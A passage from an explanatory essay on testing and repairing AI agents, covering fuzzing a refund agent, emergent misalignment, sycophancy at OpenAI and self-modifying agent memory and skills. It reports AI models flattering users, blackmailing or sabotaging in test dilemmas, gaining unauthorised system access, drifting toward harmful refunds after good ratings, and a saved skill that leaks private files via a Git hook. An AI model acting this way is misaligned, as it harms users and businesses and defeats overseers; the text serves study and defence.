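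Random mutations of the kettle message mostly produce spelling mistakes, which the agent can probably handle. A dishonest customer would write something like "Your colleague confirmed on the phone that the kettle arrived." Flipping bits will practically never turn an honest message into that sentence. Coverage won't help either, because no new branch runs when a mutation gets partway there, as one did in the "HI!" example when the fuzzer got the H right.

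ToFu depends heavily on its seeds, even when an attack is only a few characters long. With its usual seeds, it reported about 100 possible cases of tools reaching forbidden files. When Ananto and colleagues started it with no seeds, it reported one. Because FLARE leaves the task text alone, it missed a crash that an older fuzzer found. The older fuzzer rewrote user messages using prompts designed to manipulate a model, and caused the crash by overfilling the context.

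A shop could use a language model to write the mutations. The messages would be fluent, but they would tend to reuse tricks from the model's training data, whereas a person who wants a free kettle can keep changing their story until something works.

### When a tool reports a false success

A fuzzer can also change what the tools return. Engineers call this fault injection and use it to test how a system copes when something around it fails. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined what such tests can establish about an agent, using 1,191 runs in simulated retail and airline services.

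In one test, the agent asks a tool to change a flight booking. The tool returns a success message but leaves the booking as it was. If the agent then tells the customer that the flight has changed, the test shows that a false report can spread from a tool to a customer. It shows that the agent ignores evidence only if the agent had already seen the unchanged booking.

The agent relied on the false success report in 101 of 141 runs (72%). In 17 of those 101, it had already seen that the booking was unchanged. In 27 it saw the booking only afterwards, and in 57 it never looked. The 72% figure is a sound measure of how often the false report spread, but only the 17 runs can support a claim that agents disregard contrary evidence.

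The difference affects what an engineer does next. In all 30 of its runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed the false report on without rereading the booking. GPT-5.6 Luna reread the booking first in all 29 of its runs and passed the false report on once. An obvious remedy for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is to have the harness reread every booking after a change and add the result to the context. But whether a model rereads can also depend on the interface. In a separate comparison across four models, the researchers removed an interface cue that prompted the agent to reread the booking, and the number of runs that relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115.

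Automated judges had trouble reconstructing these events. He and colleagues gave a language model the trace, the tool definitions and the airline's policy, and it identified the exact step of the agent's first mistake in 34% of cases. Adding an explanation of the fault and what evidence would contradict it raised this to 49%. Even with the explanation, the judge tended to blame the agent whenever a fault was present. Of its 20 verdicts on runs in which the agent had not relied on the false information, 16 were that the agent had.

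### A fuzzing run on the refund agent

To combine these methods, the shop could start with a test copy of everything the agent can reach, including the order database, the payment service, the mailbox and the notes file, and restore the copy after every run. Otherwise, a note from one run could cause a failure in the next, and the shop wouldn't know which message caused it.

Each test case would contain an order record, a customer's message and a list of tool faults. The seeds could be 50 past messages plus a few dishonest ones written by the staff. The fuzzer would then change one thing at a time. It might mark the kettle as still in the post, have a model rewrite the message in an angrier tone, or make the payment tool time out.

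FLARE leaves the task alone because changing it would change the right answer. The shop can partly avoid this problem, because the most it should pay depends only on the order record:

limit = price − earlier refunds, if the kettle has arrived; otherwise 0

Code can compare this limit with what the test payment service paid out, whatever the customer wrote. Checking for refunds that are too small is harder, because in a rewritten message the customer may ask for a replacement kettle instead of a refund.

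To measure coverage, the fuzzer could record which tool call follows which. Counting the identity check, the agent has five tools. At the start of a run and after each call, the agent can call any of the five or end the run. That gives 6 × 6, or 36, possible steps. Also recording whether the kettle has arrived and whether the shop has already paid a refund multiplies this by four, to 144. A person could read the whole list and would immediately notice some entries, such as a refund that follows another refund.

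Each test case needs several runs because the agent's sampled output can vary. At 20 seconds a run and ten runs per case, the shop could test at most 432 cases a day on one copy of the agent.

Suppose the payment tool pays £42 and then times out before confirming. The agent receives an error, tries again and pays another £42. The trace contains a new step, and the total exceeds the limit. The engineer replays the saved model outputs through the harness without calling the model, and the double payment happens every time. The fix belongs in the payment code, which can give each refund a reference number and ignore any request that repeats a number. The engineer can then test the fix thousands of times with a stand-in for the model.

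A replay is less informative if the agent pays a refund because a customer claims that a colleague approved it. The replay shows only that the model asked for the payment and the harness made it. The shop can still have the refund tool check the return status itself, which would block the payment but wouldn't explain why the model asked for it.

### Agents as accidental fuzzers

The double payment also suggests that the agent acts like a fuzzer on the systems around it. The shop's staff issue refunds through a form that probably makes them open an order first and greys out the button after one click. The agent can call any tool at any time, with any arguments that fit the format. A payment service may have worked for years partly because every request came from that form.

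The evidence for this idea is indirect. While ToFu was running, four of the servers damaged the host computer, although the fuzzer sent them only calls in the correct format. One deleted files outside its workspace, one followed a path outside its own folder, one shut down other programs' terminal sessions, and one started new processes without limit. Tools can therefore do harm when they receive valid calls that their programmers didn't expect. But those calls came from a fuzzer, so they don't show that agents make similar ones. The evidence about agents comes from bug reports like the ones Chen and colleagues collected, in which real models left out arguments or added unexpected ones and the surrounding code crashed, though these reports don't show how often this happens.

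Unlike a fuzzer, which tries to reach new code, an agent tries to finish a task, so most of its runs will probably repeat a few familiar sequences. It is most likely to depart from them after an error, when the system may already be in an unusual state. A fuzzer also normally runs on a copy of the system that engineers can reset, whereas the refund agent would make its unplanned calls to the real payment service.

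The shop could test the idea without much work. It could record a month of calls from the agent and a month from the staff's form, replay both on the test copy, and compare the errors per thousand calls.

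## Can a fault in a model be located and repaired?

An engineer can repair the double payment because a replay traces it to the payment code. If the agent pays a refund because a customer claims a colleague approved it, the fault is harder to repair, since that decision comes from the weights. The two faults can look much the same to customers. In 2025, two large AI companies dealt with complaints of this sort that had very different causes.

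### Three infrastructure bugs at Anthropic

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining that the answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), these complaints were at first hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. They kept coming, so the company investigated and found three bugs, all in the software and servers that run the models:

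- **Routing:** from 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how the servers shared their load made it much worse. In the worst hour, it affected 16%. Engineers corrected the routing rules on 4 September.
- **Corrupted output:** from 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. An answer in English might have a Thai word in the middle. Engineers reversed the change on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters.
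- **Lost tokens:** new code for choosing tokens triggered a hidden bug in a compiler, and the most probable token sometimes disappeared from consideration. Engineers began reversing this change on 4 September.

The third bug first surfaced in December 2024, when engineers noticed that the top token sometimes vanished at a temperature of zero and added a workaround. Parts of the program calculated with different numbers of digits, so they could differ on which token was most probable. In August 2025 the engineers fixed this mismatch and removed the workaround, thinking they no longer needed it. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The fault was a Heisenbug in Gray's sense, because the shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results depending on the batch size, on what ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools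 were on. The engineers eventually wrote a short piece of code that reproduced the error, and they replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation.

Anthropic's tests missed all three bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read. But once they found a bug, they could usually say what was wrong and change only that.

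### A sycophantic update at OpenAI

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that staff monitored the update and could see by Sunday that it was a mistake. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, to limit the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

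Automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead with the release. It had no test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec already told models not to be sycophantic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Spec has an entire section on this.

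The update combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's tentative explanation is that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Willison compared OpenAI's account to a good postmortem of an outage, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug". The timeline does read like a postmortem, but OpenAI could only list factors that might have contributed, whereas Anthropic could identify the faulty calculation.

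Restoring the old version worked because nobody had to know the cause. OpenAI still had the earlier weights, and millions of people had already used them. To repair the new model, OpenAI would have had to guess what to change, retrain it, and rely on tests that had just missed the problem. Anthropic also reversed a change on Sonnet 4, although it could not reproduce the bug there. But a rollback also discards any improvements in the update, and it only helps if an earlier version lacks the fault.

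### Why there is no faulty line

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can combine badly. Suppose training compares an honest reply with a flattering one. The main reward signal gives the honest reply 1.0 and the flattering reply 0.6. Two new signals, both based on what users like, each give the honest reply 0.3 and the flattering reply 0.8. The total reward is a weighted average of the three signals.

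| Weight of each signal | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Main 70%, one new signal 30% | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Main 40%, two new signals 30% each | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Either new signal would pass a test on its own, because the honest reply would still score higher than the flattering one, but training with both begins to favour flattery. Asking which signal contains the bug therefore makes little sense.

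Training then spreads the effect through the network. At each step, the software adjusts all the weights it is training at once:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w is the list of weights, L measures the error, ∇L is the slope of the error with respect to each weight, and η sets the size of the step. After many thousands of steps, each weight is the sum of small adjustments for manners, grammar, arithmetic and everything else in the data. A weight that contributes to flattery therefore probably contributes to many other things too.

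In 2015, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, called this problem CACE, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the distribution of one input to a model changes, the importance of all the others may change too. Changing the training settings or the choice of data can have similar effects. The paper also warns that improving an input can make a model worse. Suppose a shop trains a model to predict delivery dates from a warehouse estimate that is always two days too short. The model learns to add two days. If somebody then corrects the warehouse estimate, every prediction will be two days late.

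The maxim is an exaggeration, because a small change to the training data will leave most answers nearly the same. But it is hard to predict which answers will change.

### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o (giving it a further, much smaller round of training) on 6,000 Python coding tasks. Each answer contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in reply to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

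Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that in the original results, the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, object that the researchers picked the eight afterwards because the answers were interesting, so the 6% is a better guide to how far the effect spreads.

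Two control experiments help rule out simpler explanations. Training on secure answers to the same tasks didn't make the model broadly misaligned. Neither did training on the same insecure answers when the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security course. The code in this second control was identical to the original insecure code, so the difference must have come from what the request implied about the assistant that supplied it.

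The effect has been reproduced, but not in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein found it in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they tested showed it in both training runs, and those two each had more than 200 billion weights. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that insecure code lowered alignment in all four of the large models it tested. Other training data can also cause the effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced it by training GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance.

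"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" proposes that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, including malicious ones. Making such a character more active is an easy way for later training to make bad answers more likely, but it also brings out the character's other habits. The researchers looked for evidence in the model's activations, the numbers a network calculates while it processes text. They split the activations into 2.1 million features, found the ones that had risen most after training on bad answers, and tested the effect of each. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named "toxic persona", is most active on text such as quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

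Nadaf found something similar in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights before any harmful training. Nadaf gave the model the same responses twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one, and used the differences in its activations to define a small set of directions. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random ones changed nothing. Adding them to the untouched model produced misalignment at rates of up to 45.4%. This is good evidence that the structure existed before the fine-tuning and that the bad data activated it. However, the evidence comes from one model, which didn't show the original contrast between insecure code and its educational version. Training on insecure code gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, and training on the educational version gave 4.5% to 8.0%.

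Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. This is slightly hopeful for developers because it suggests that side effects aren't completely random. But discovering which unrelated behaviours are linked in a model takes a lot of work.

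### Repair by further training

The most direct repair is to train the model again on good examples. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the misaligned GPT-4o on correct code, and after about 120 examples its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead lowered the rate to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tried the same kind of repair with 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when instructed to write its answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure-code data, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, compared with zero for the original GPT-4o. That rate is small, but repeating the usual questions more times wouldn't have revealed it.

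The problem was much larger when the good and bad examples were in the same dataset. With 20% insecure code and 80% good conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the usual questions and 22.3% of the time with the Python instruction. Another experiment used training data that was 20% fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and 80% ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. The educational version, one of the original controls, had seemed not to cause misalignment, but GPT-4.1 trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with a similar educational note.

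So a behaviour can return on a prompt nobody tested. Prompts that resemble the bad training data are an obvious place to look, but a developer may not know what that data looked like. Suppose retraining stops the refund agent from believing customers who mention a phone call with a colleague. It might still pay a customer who mentions an email from a colleague.

### Training on reasons

A better repair would change how the model behaves in situations unlike those in its training data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to do this at Anthropic. Their tests put Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

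| Further training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the assistant also explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

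Every example in the second row showed the assistant refusing to do something very like what the test tempted it to do, yet the rate fell only from 22% to 15%. Explanations lowered the rate much more. The advice data was the most efficient, even though it contained only conversations in which the user, not the AI, had to make the decision. The quality of the replies also mattered, as the rate was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's written principles.

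Training on test-like dilemmas improved the score on that test without reducing misbehaviour in separate automated audits, while the model trained on advice did better on both. The narrow repair is dangerous because the test no longer reveals the problem, even though most of it remains. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

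Kutasov and colleagues also came close to locating the fault. They considered whether some of the training had accidentally rewarded bad behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools and so hadn't prepared the model to act as an agent. Adding unused tool definitions and more varied instructions to that training helped. This diagnosis is far less exact than a line number, but the developers could still use it to decide what to change.

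These results come from a limited set of tests on Anthropic's own models, and the researchers don't fully understand why some of the methods work. Seven months later, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because training on reasons can generalize further than training on examples without yet being reliable.

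Progress is easier to see on failures that somebody can already measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to work on ten of them, including deception, sycophancy and prompt injection, in open models with two to seven billion weights. The agents proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour, and kept improving their scores on three to five benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

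closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model answers 60% of the questions honestly before training and 90% afterwards, it has closed 75% of the gap to 100% (0.3 / 0.4). The overall result was the geometric mean of these fractions across the benchmarks, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one benchmark.

For all ten failures, the best method improved performance on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and it still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvement didn't generalise when the agents optimised a single benchmark, which agrees with what Kutasov and colleagues found about training on one kind of test. In a separate trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, the agents had to work on all ten failures together, because repairing one can make another worse. Their best method scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version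 Anthropic released. Chen, Wen and Kirchner didn't test whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks.

### Edits inside the model

Even when a few directions in the activations control a behaviour, removing them may not repair the model. Subtracting the toxic persona feature suppresses misalignment while the model runs, but the tendency stays in the weights. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the weights after the harmful training, and the tendency survived all of them. In the clearest case, about 97% of the structure had re-formed in the part the edit had cleared. Blocking the directions during training worked, but it also stopped the model from learning the intended task.

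Such features currently seem more useful for detecting a fault than for removing it. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. A developer who saw this increase could stop and inspect the data.

Researchers have also become less ambitious about taking models apart. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team described its move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Lindsey reports a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now spends more time finding the causes of particular unwanted behaviours. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one of the newer tools, which turns activations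 into explanations in ordinary language. Such an explanation might suggest why the refund agent trusted a customer. To test it, an engineer would have to change the activations and see whether the decision changed too.

### Tracing behaviour to training data

Another approach is to look for the training examples responsible. If training takes one small step of size η on an example z, the log-probability of some later output y changes by about

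Δ log p(y) ≈ η ∇log p(y) · ∇log p(z)

The product is large and positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, so in principle an engineer could rank the training examples by how much each one made a bad output more likely. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) applies this idea to emergent misalignment by comparing the gradients of insecure-code examples with those of the harmful answers.

Nadaf's measurements suggest that such rankings can mislead. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers, with a cosine similarity of 0.0192 (1 would mean exactly the same direction). But a step on harmless conversation scored 0.0233, and a step on insecure code that no longer matched its prompts scored 0.0316. An engineer who ranked the three datasets by this score would have blamed the harmless conversation before the original insecure code, the actual cause.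 The method did better when the datasets contained identical code and differed only in its stated purpose. The insecure version then pushed harder towards misaligned answers than the educational one in 69% of the question groups.

Removing the suspect data and retraining is a more direct test, and OpenAI could use it to check its theory about thumbs-up ratings. But the result might depend on which other changes were kept, and each combination would need its own training run.

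### Filters outside the model

A developer can also leave the model alone and block its bad outputs, as the refund tool's check on the return status would. A filter that has to judge text is less dependable than one that can look up the right answer. Suppose that 50 refunds in 10,000 are wrong, and that a filter catches 95% of those but also blocks 1% of the correct ones. It will stop about 47 wrong refunds and 100 correct ones, so about two thirds of the refunds it blocks will be correct. Sculley and colleagues describe another problem with adding one model to correct another. The second model is fitted to the first model's current mistakes, so a later improvement to the first model can make the whole system worse.

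Some incidents need more than one kind of repair. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, after a configuration error in the test environment let them reach the internet. In a fourth case, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given a model internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two tendencies in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. An engineer can correct the configuration and check that it stays correct. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, so knowing about them had not been enough to remove them.

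### Ordinary patches also cause regressions

A programmer might reply that none of this is special to AI. Ordinary software also has many regressions, which are faults that a change introduces into something that used to work. Anthropic's third bug appeared because engineers fixed an older one. Sculley and colleagues mention the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

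Patches to ordinary code can also be unsafe, but engineers can usually limit the search for what went wrong. They can see which parts of a program call the function they changed, and after a regression they can often find out how the change caused it. Anthropic's engineers, for example, eventually reproduced their bug in a few lines of code. In contrast, nobody would have predicted from reading 6,000 insecure Python programs that a model trained on them would praise Nazis.

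### Regression tests and staged release

Developers can still find many regressions with regression tests, which repeat old checks after every change. For a model, the size of the test determines what it can detect. Chen, Wen and Kirchner rejected any method if the 95% confidence interval for its score on a general ability was entirely below the original model's. All ten winning methods passed, even though the ability to follow instructions fell in all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

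The test had 200 prompts. If a model passes a share p of n prompts, its 95% interval extends on each side by about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At a pass rate of 70%, each confidence interval extends 6.4 points either way, so the two intervals separate only after a drop of nearly 13 points. Detecting a 3-point drop by the same rule would take about 3,600 prompts. The ten results together are more informative than any single one, because all ten scores fell. If scores were equally likely to rise or fall, that would happen about once in 1,000 times. The results aren't fully independent, since they share the same prompts, but the loss is probably real.

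Testing during training can also help. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, models usually learned the narrow task before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Developers can do this only if they save versions during training and test them on unrelated subjects. The results of Kutasov and colleagues and of Dubiński and colleagues suggest that developers should also keep some tests entirely out of training, and test with prompts that resemble any data they have doubts about.

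In a staged release, a small group of users gets the new version first. This limits harm while developers compare the two versions, but rare faults are hard to detect. Suppose a bug affects 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's routing error did at first, and raises the share of bad ratings on those requests from 2% to 10%. The overall share of bad ratings would rise from 2% to 2.064%. A company would need about 750,000 ratings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

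A larger trial wouldn't have helped OpenAI, because trial users liked the sycophantic model. More ratings would only have made the wrong conclusion look more certain. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its expert testers' impressions and block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when the other results look good.

The shop could use the same methods on a smaller scale. Before switching to a new model, it could run its saved messages through both versions, then send one customer in 20 to the new one and compare the refunds with the order records. It would also need to keep the old version available, if the model's provider allows that. Restoring the old model would not undo what the new one had written in the notes file, so the shop would have to restore the file too.

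## What changes when an agent can rewrite parts of its own program?

The only part of its own program that the refund agent can change is its notes file. Other agents can also change their instructions, the code of their harness or the weights of their model. Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026), in *PRECEPT*, a study of whether coding agents learn from their own security mistakes, divide an agent into a fixed part and a part B that learning may alter. After each round of work,

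B(t+1) = L(B(t), E(t))

where E(t) holds the traces and test results from that round, and L is the procedure that learns from them. Any test of such an agent is a test of one particular B, and the next customer may meet a different one.

### Five layers an agent can change

| Layer | How long a change lasts | Who can inspect it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Until the run ends or the harness condenses the text | Anyone who has the trace | Start a new run |
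| Stored memory | Across runs, until somebody deletes it | Anyone who can open the store, which may hold thousands of entries | Delete the entry or restore an older copy |
| Instruction and skill files | Until the next edit | Anyone who can read the language | Restore the older file |
| Harness code | Until the next edit | Programmers | Restore the older code and restart |
| Weights | Until the next training | Nobody can read the change directly, so people have to test for it | Load the older weights |

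Every agent changes its context, because each step adds text to it. In late 2026, coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code also have memory features and read an instruction file (AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md) in every session. Many can load skills, which are procedures saved for later tasks, usually as text files. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested skills in Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw. Hermes has a built-in background review that turns finished work into new skills.

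The best-documented changes to harness code and weights come from research systems. Live-SWE-Agent, which the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers, changes its own harness, mainly its tools, while it works on a task. SEAgent, which operates a computer, trains its own model on tasks built around its recent failures.

An agent with a memory feature may not use it to change how it behaves later. Guo and colleagues tested Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, all running on the same Qwen model. The agents fixed a security flaw, then got a task with the same type of flaw in a new session. Memory was on, but none of the 36 later sessions the researchers checked contained any trace of the fix. The agents reintroduced the flaw in 26.7% of runs, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the first flaw. When asked to write a note, the agents did so in 28 of 36 cases,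 but nearly half of the notes tied the lesson to function or field names from the original task.

Undoing a change is harder when text has moved between layers. An agent can copy a customer's sentence from its context into its notes and later work the note into a skill. Deleting the note then leaves the skill in place. When the text has stayed in memory, deletion seems to work well. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for harmful changes to memory, unsafe behaviour fell substantially once the researchers removed the altered memory.

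### Writable memory and executable code

The EDSAC programmers rewrote instructions to step through a list of numbers. Self-modifying code could also replace conditional branching, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). A program could overwrite one of its jump instructions when a condition changed, instead of testing the condition on every pass.

Engineers later had a strong security reason to restrict this. In 1988 the Morris worm spread partly through a buffer overflow that put the worm's machine instructions into a Unix service's memory, where the computer ran them. In the early 2000s, processors and operating systems began to block this kind of attack by letting a program write to a region of memory or execute it, but not both. OpenBSD adopted the rule in 2003, and Windows XP gained a version of it in 2004.

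Some legitimate programs need an exception because they have to write new instructions and then execute them. A just-in-time compiler, for example, translates parts of a program into machine code while the program is running, which is how web browsers run JavaScript quickly. Operating systems allow this with restrictions, such as having the compiler switch a region of memory from writable to executable when it has finished writing, and some grant the permission only to approved programs. The definition of the programming language also limits what the compiler should produce.

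The same protection can't separate the refund agent's notes from its instructions, because both are data to the processor. A Python script is also data, but the interpreter runs the file it is given as the program and doesn't execute text in other files that the program opens. A model receives notes and instructions in one sequence of tokens, and any token in it can affect the next one. How reliably the model follows the ranking of message roles depends on its training.

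The shop could require each note to consist of an order number, an amount and a reason from a fixed list. Code could then reject anything else, and the agent couldn't write a policy into the file. But a model can still infer a policy from the records. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the model a memory of past actions and the feedback they had earned, followed by a new request. None of the seven models did anything unsafe without the memory, but with it they chose an action that had earned good feedback before but harmed the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average. In a medical example, a model advised deep breathing to a user who had been shot.

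Telling the models to treat memories as references, not rules, lowered the average to 51.4%. Such a label is useful, but it is far weaker than a processor's block on executing a region of memory. A dependable restriction has to come from outside the model. For instance, the harness can make the instruction file read-only, or it can hold new notes in a draft until a person or a test approves them. Holding notes for approval would be the closest equivalent of the just-in-time compiler's exception.

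### How one exception becomes a rule

Suppose a customer reports that the glass body of the kettle from order 7402 arrived in pieces. Posting broken glass is dangerous, so a member of staff approves a refund without a return. The agent pays £42, and the customer gives the service five stars. The agent could then write either of these notes:

- "Order 7402: refunded £42 without a return. Staff approved this because of broken glass."
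- "Damaged kettles: refund without a return. Customers appreciate it."

The second note looks more useful, but it leaves out the order, the reason and the approval. A week later, another customer complains of a cracked lid. The second note is in the context, so the agent pays at once, gets another good rating and adds a line saying the approach works well. Two notes now support a practice that the shop's instructions forbid. Nobody has attacked the agent, and an employee who read only the latest trace might think the shop had changed its policy.

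Shao and colleagues saw something very similar in a simulation. A customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of requests and stored its experiences, and the researchers tested it on the same ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with high ratings. One simulated history can't establish how often this happens, but in this case a good result at round 50 did not predict the result at round 60.

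The shop could prevent the wrong payment by recording the staff member's decision in the entry for order 7402, which the agent can't edit. The refund tool would then require either a return or an approval for that order. The harness could also give the agent only the notes about the current order, so a note about one kettle couldn't affect the refund for another.

### Misevolution

Shao and colleagues use "misevolution" for self-change that leads to unintended and harmful results. They looked for it in an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the arrangement of its model calls). For the memory test, a coding agent drew up strategies from three rounds of ordinary bug fixing. For the workflow test, a program searched for the arrangement that scored best on ordinary coding tasks. The researchers then asked both systems for harmful code.

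| Measure | Before the change | After the change | After a simple remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: refused the request | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: produced working harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: refused the request | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: produced working harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The remedies were short instructions, like the one about treating memories as references. The winning workflow did not look dangerous. It generated three answers independently, then used another model call to choose among them. For a harmful request, that call could favour the most detailed answer, which was also the most harmful.

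Changes to weights had a more gradual effect. Safety fell in every self-trained model tested, and under one training method it declined steadily over 200 steps. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

The figures for tools are harder to interpret. Agents wrote a tool for one task and could then reuse it in a second task where a flaw could do damage. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of cases ended unsafely. But the test had no comparison group of agents that wrote fresh code each time, so we can't conclude from it that keeping tools made the agents less safe. In a separate test, agents decided whether to adopt public software projects that contained hidden malicious code. The best model refused only 7.3% of them. Telling agents to assess each project's safety before deciding raised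 this rate to 69.0%.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stored experience makes agents less safe because of its content or because any long addition to the context might distract a model from its safety training. The agents collected experience only from harmless tasks, and their weights never changed. On a set of harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o's rate of compliance rose from 37% to 51% with the stored experience, but only to 38% with extra instructions of the same length. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 17% to 22% with the experience and stayed at 17% with the extra instructions. The content was therefore responsible. Most of it described how to get things done, with nothing about when to stop, and supplying more notes at a time made the agents less safe. None of the seven models returned to its original level of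 safety as it gained experience. Storing examples of refusals helped, but the agents then refused harmless requests too.

A skill saved during a malicious task can also cause harm in a later, innocent one. In an example from Mao and colleagues, a user asks Claude Code for a Git hook (a script that runs automatically when a programmer saves work) that sends private settings files to an outside address. The agent saves the procedure as a skill. In a later session, somebody asks for the project's standard hooks, and the agent follows the skill and leaks the files, which it doesn't do when given the same request without the skill.

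Mao and colleagues ran this kind of test on 21 combinations of an agent and a method for writing skills. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in a new session that contained only harmless tasks. Half of the earlier tasks were malicious, a much larger share than most agents would meet, and all four agents ran on the same model, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. Checking each skill when the agent wrote it and again when it was retrieved for a later task cut the rate of harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%.

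### The Darwin Gödel Machine

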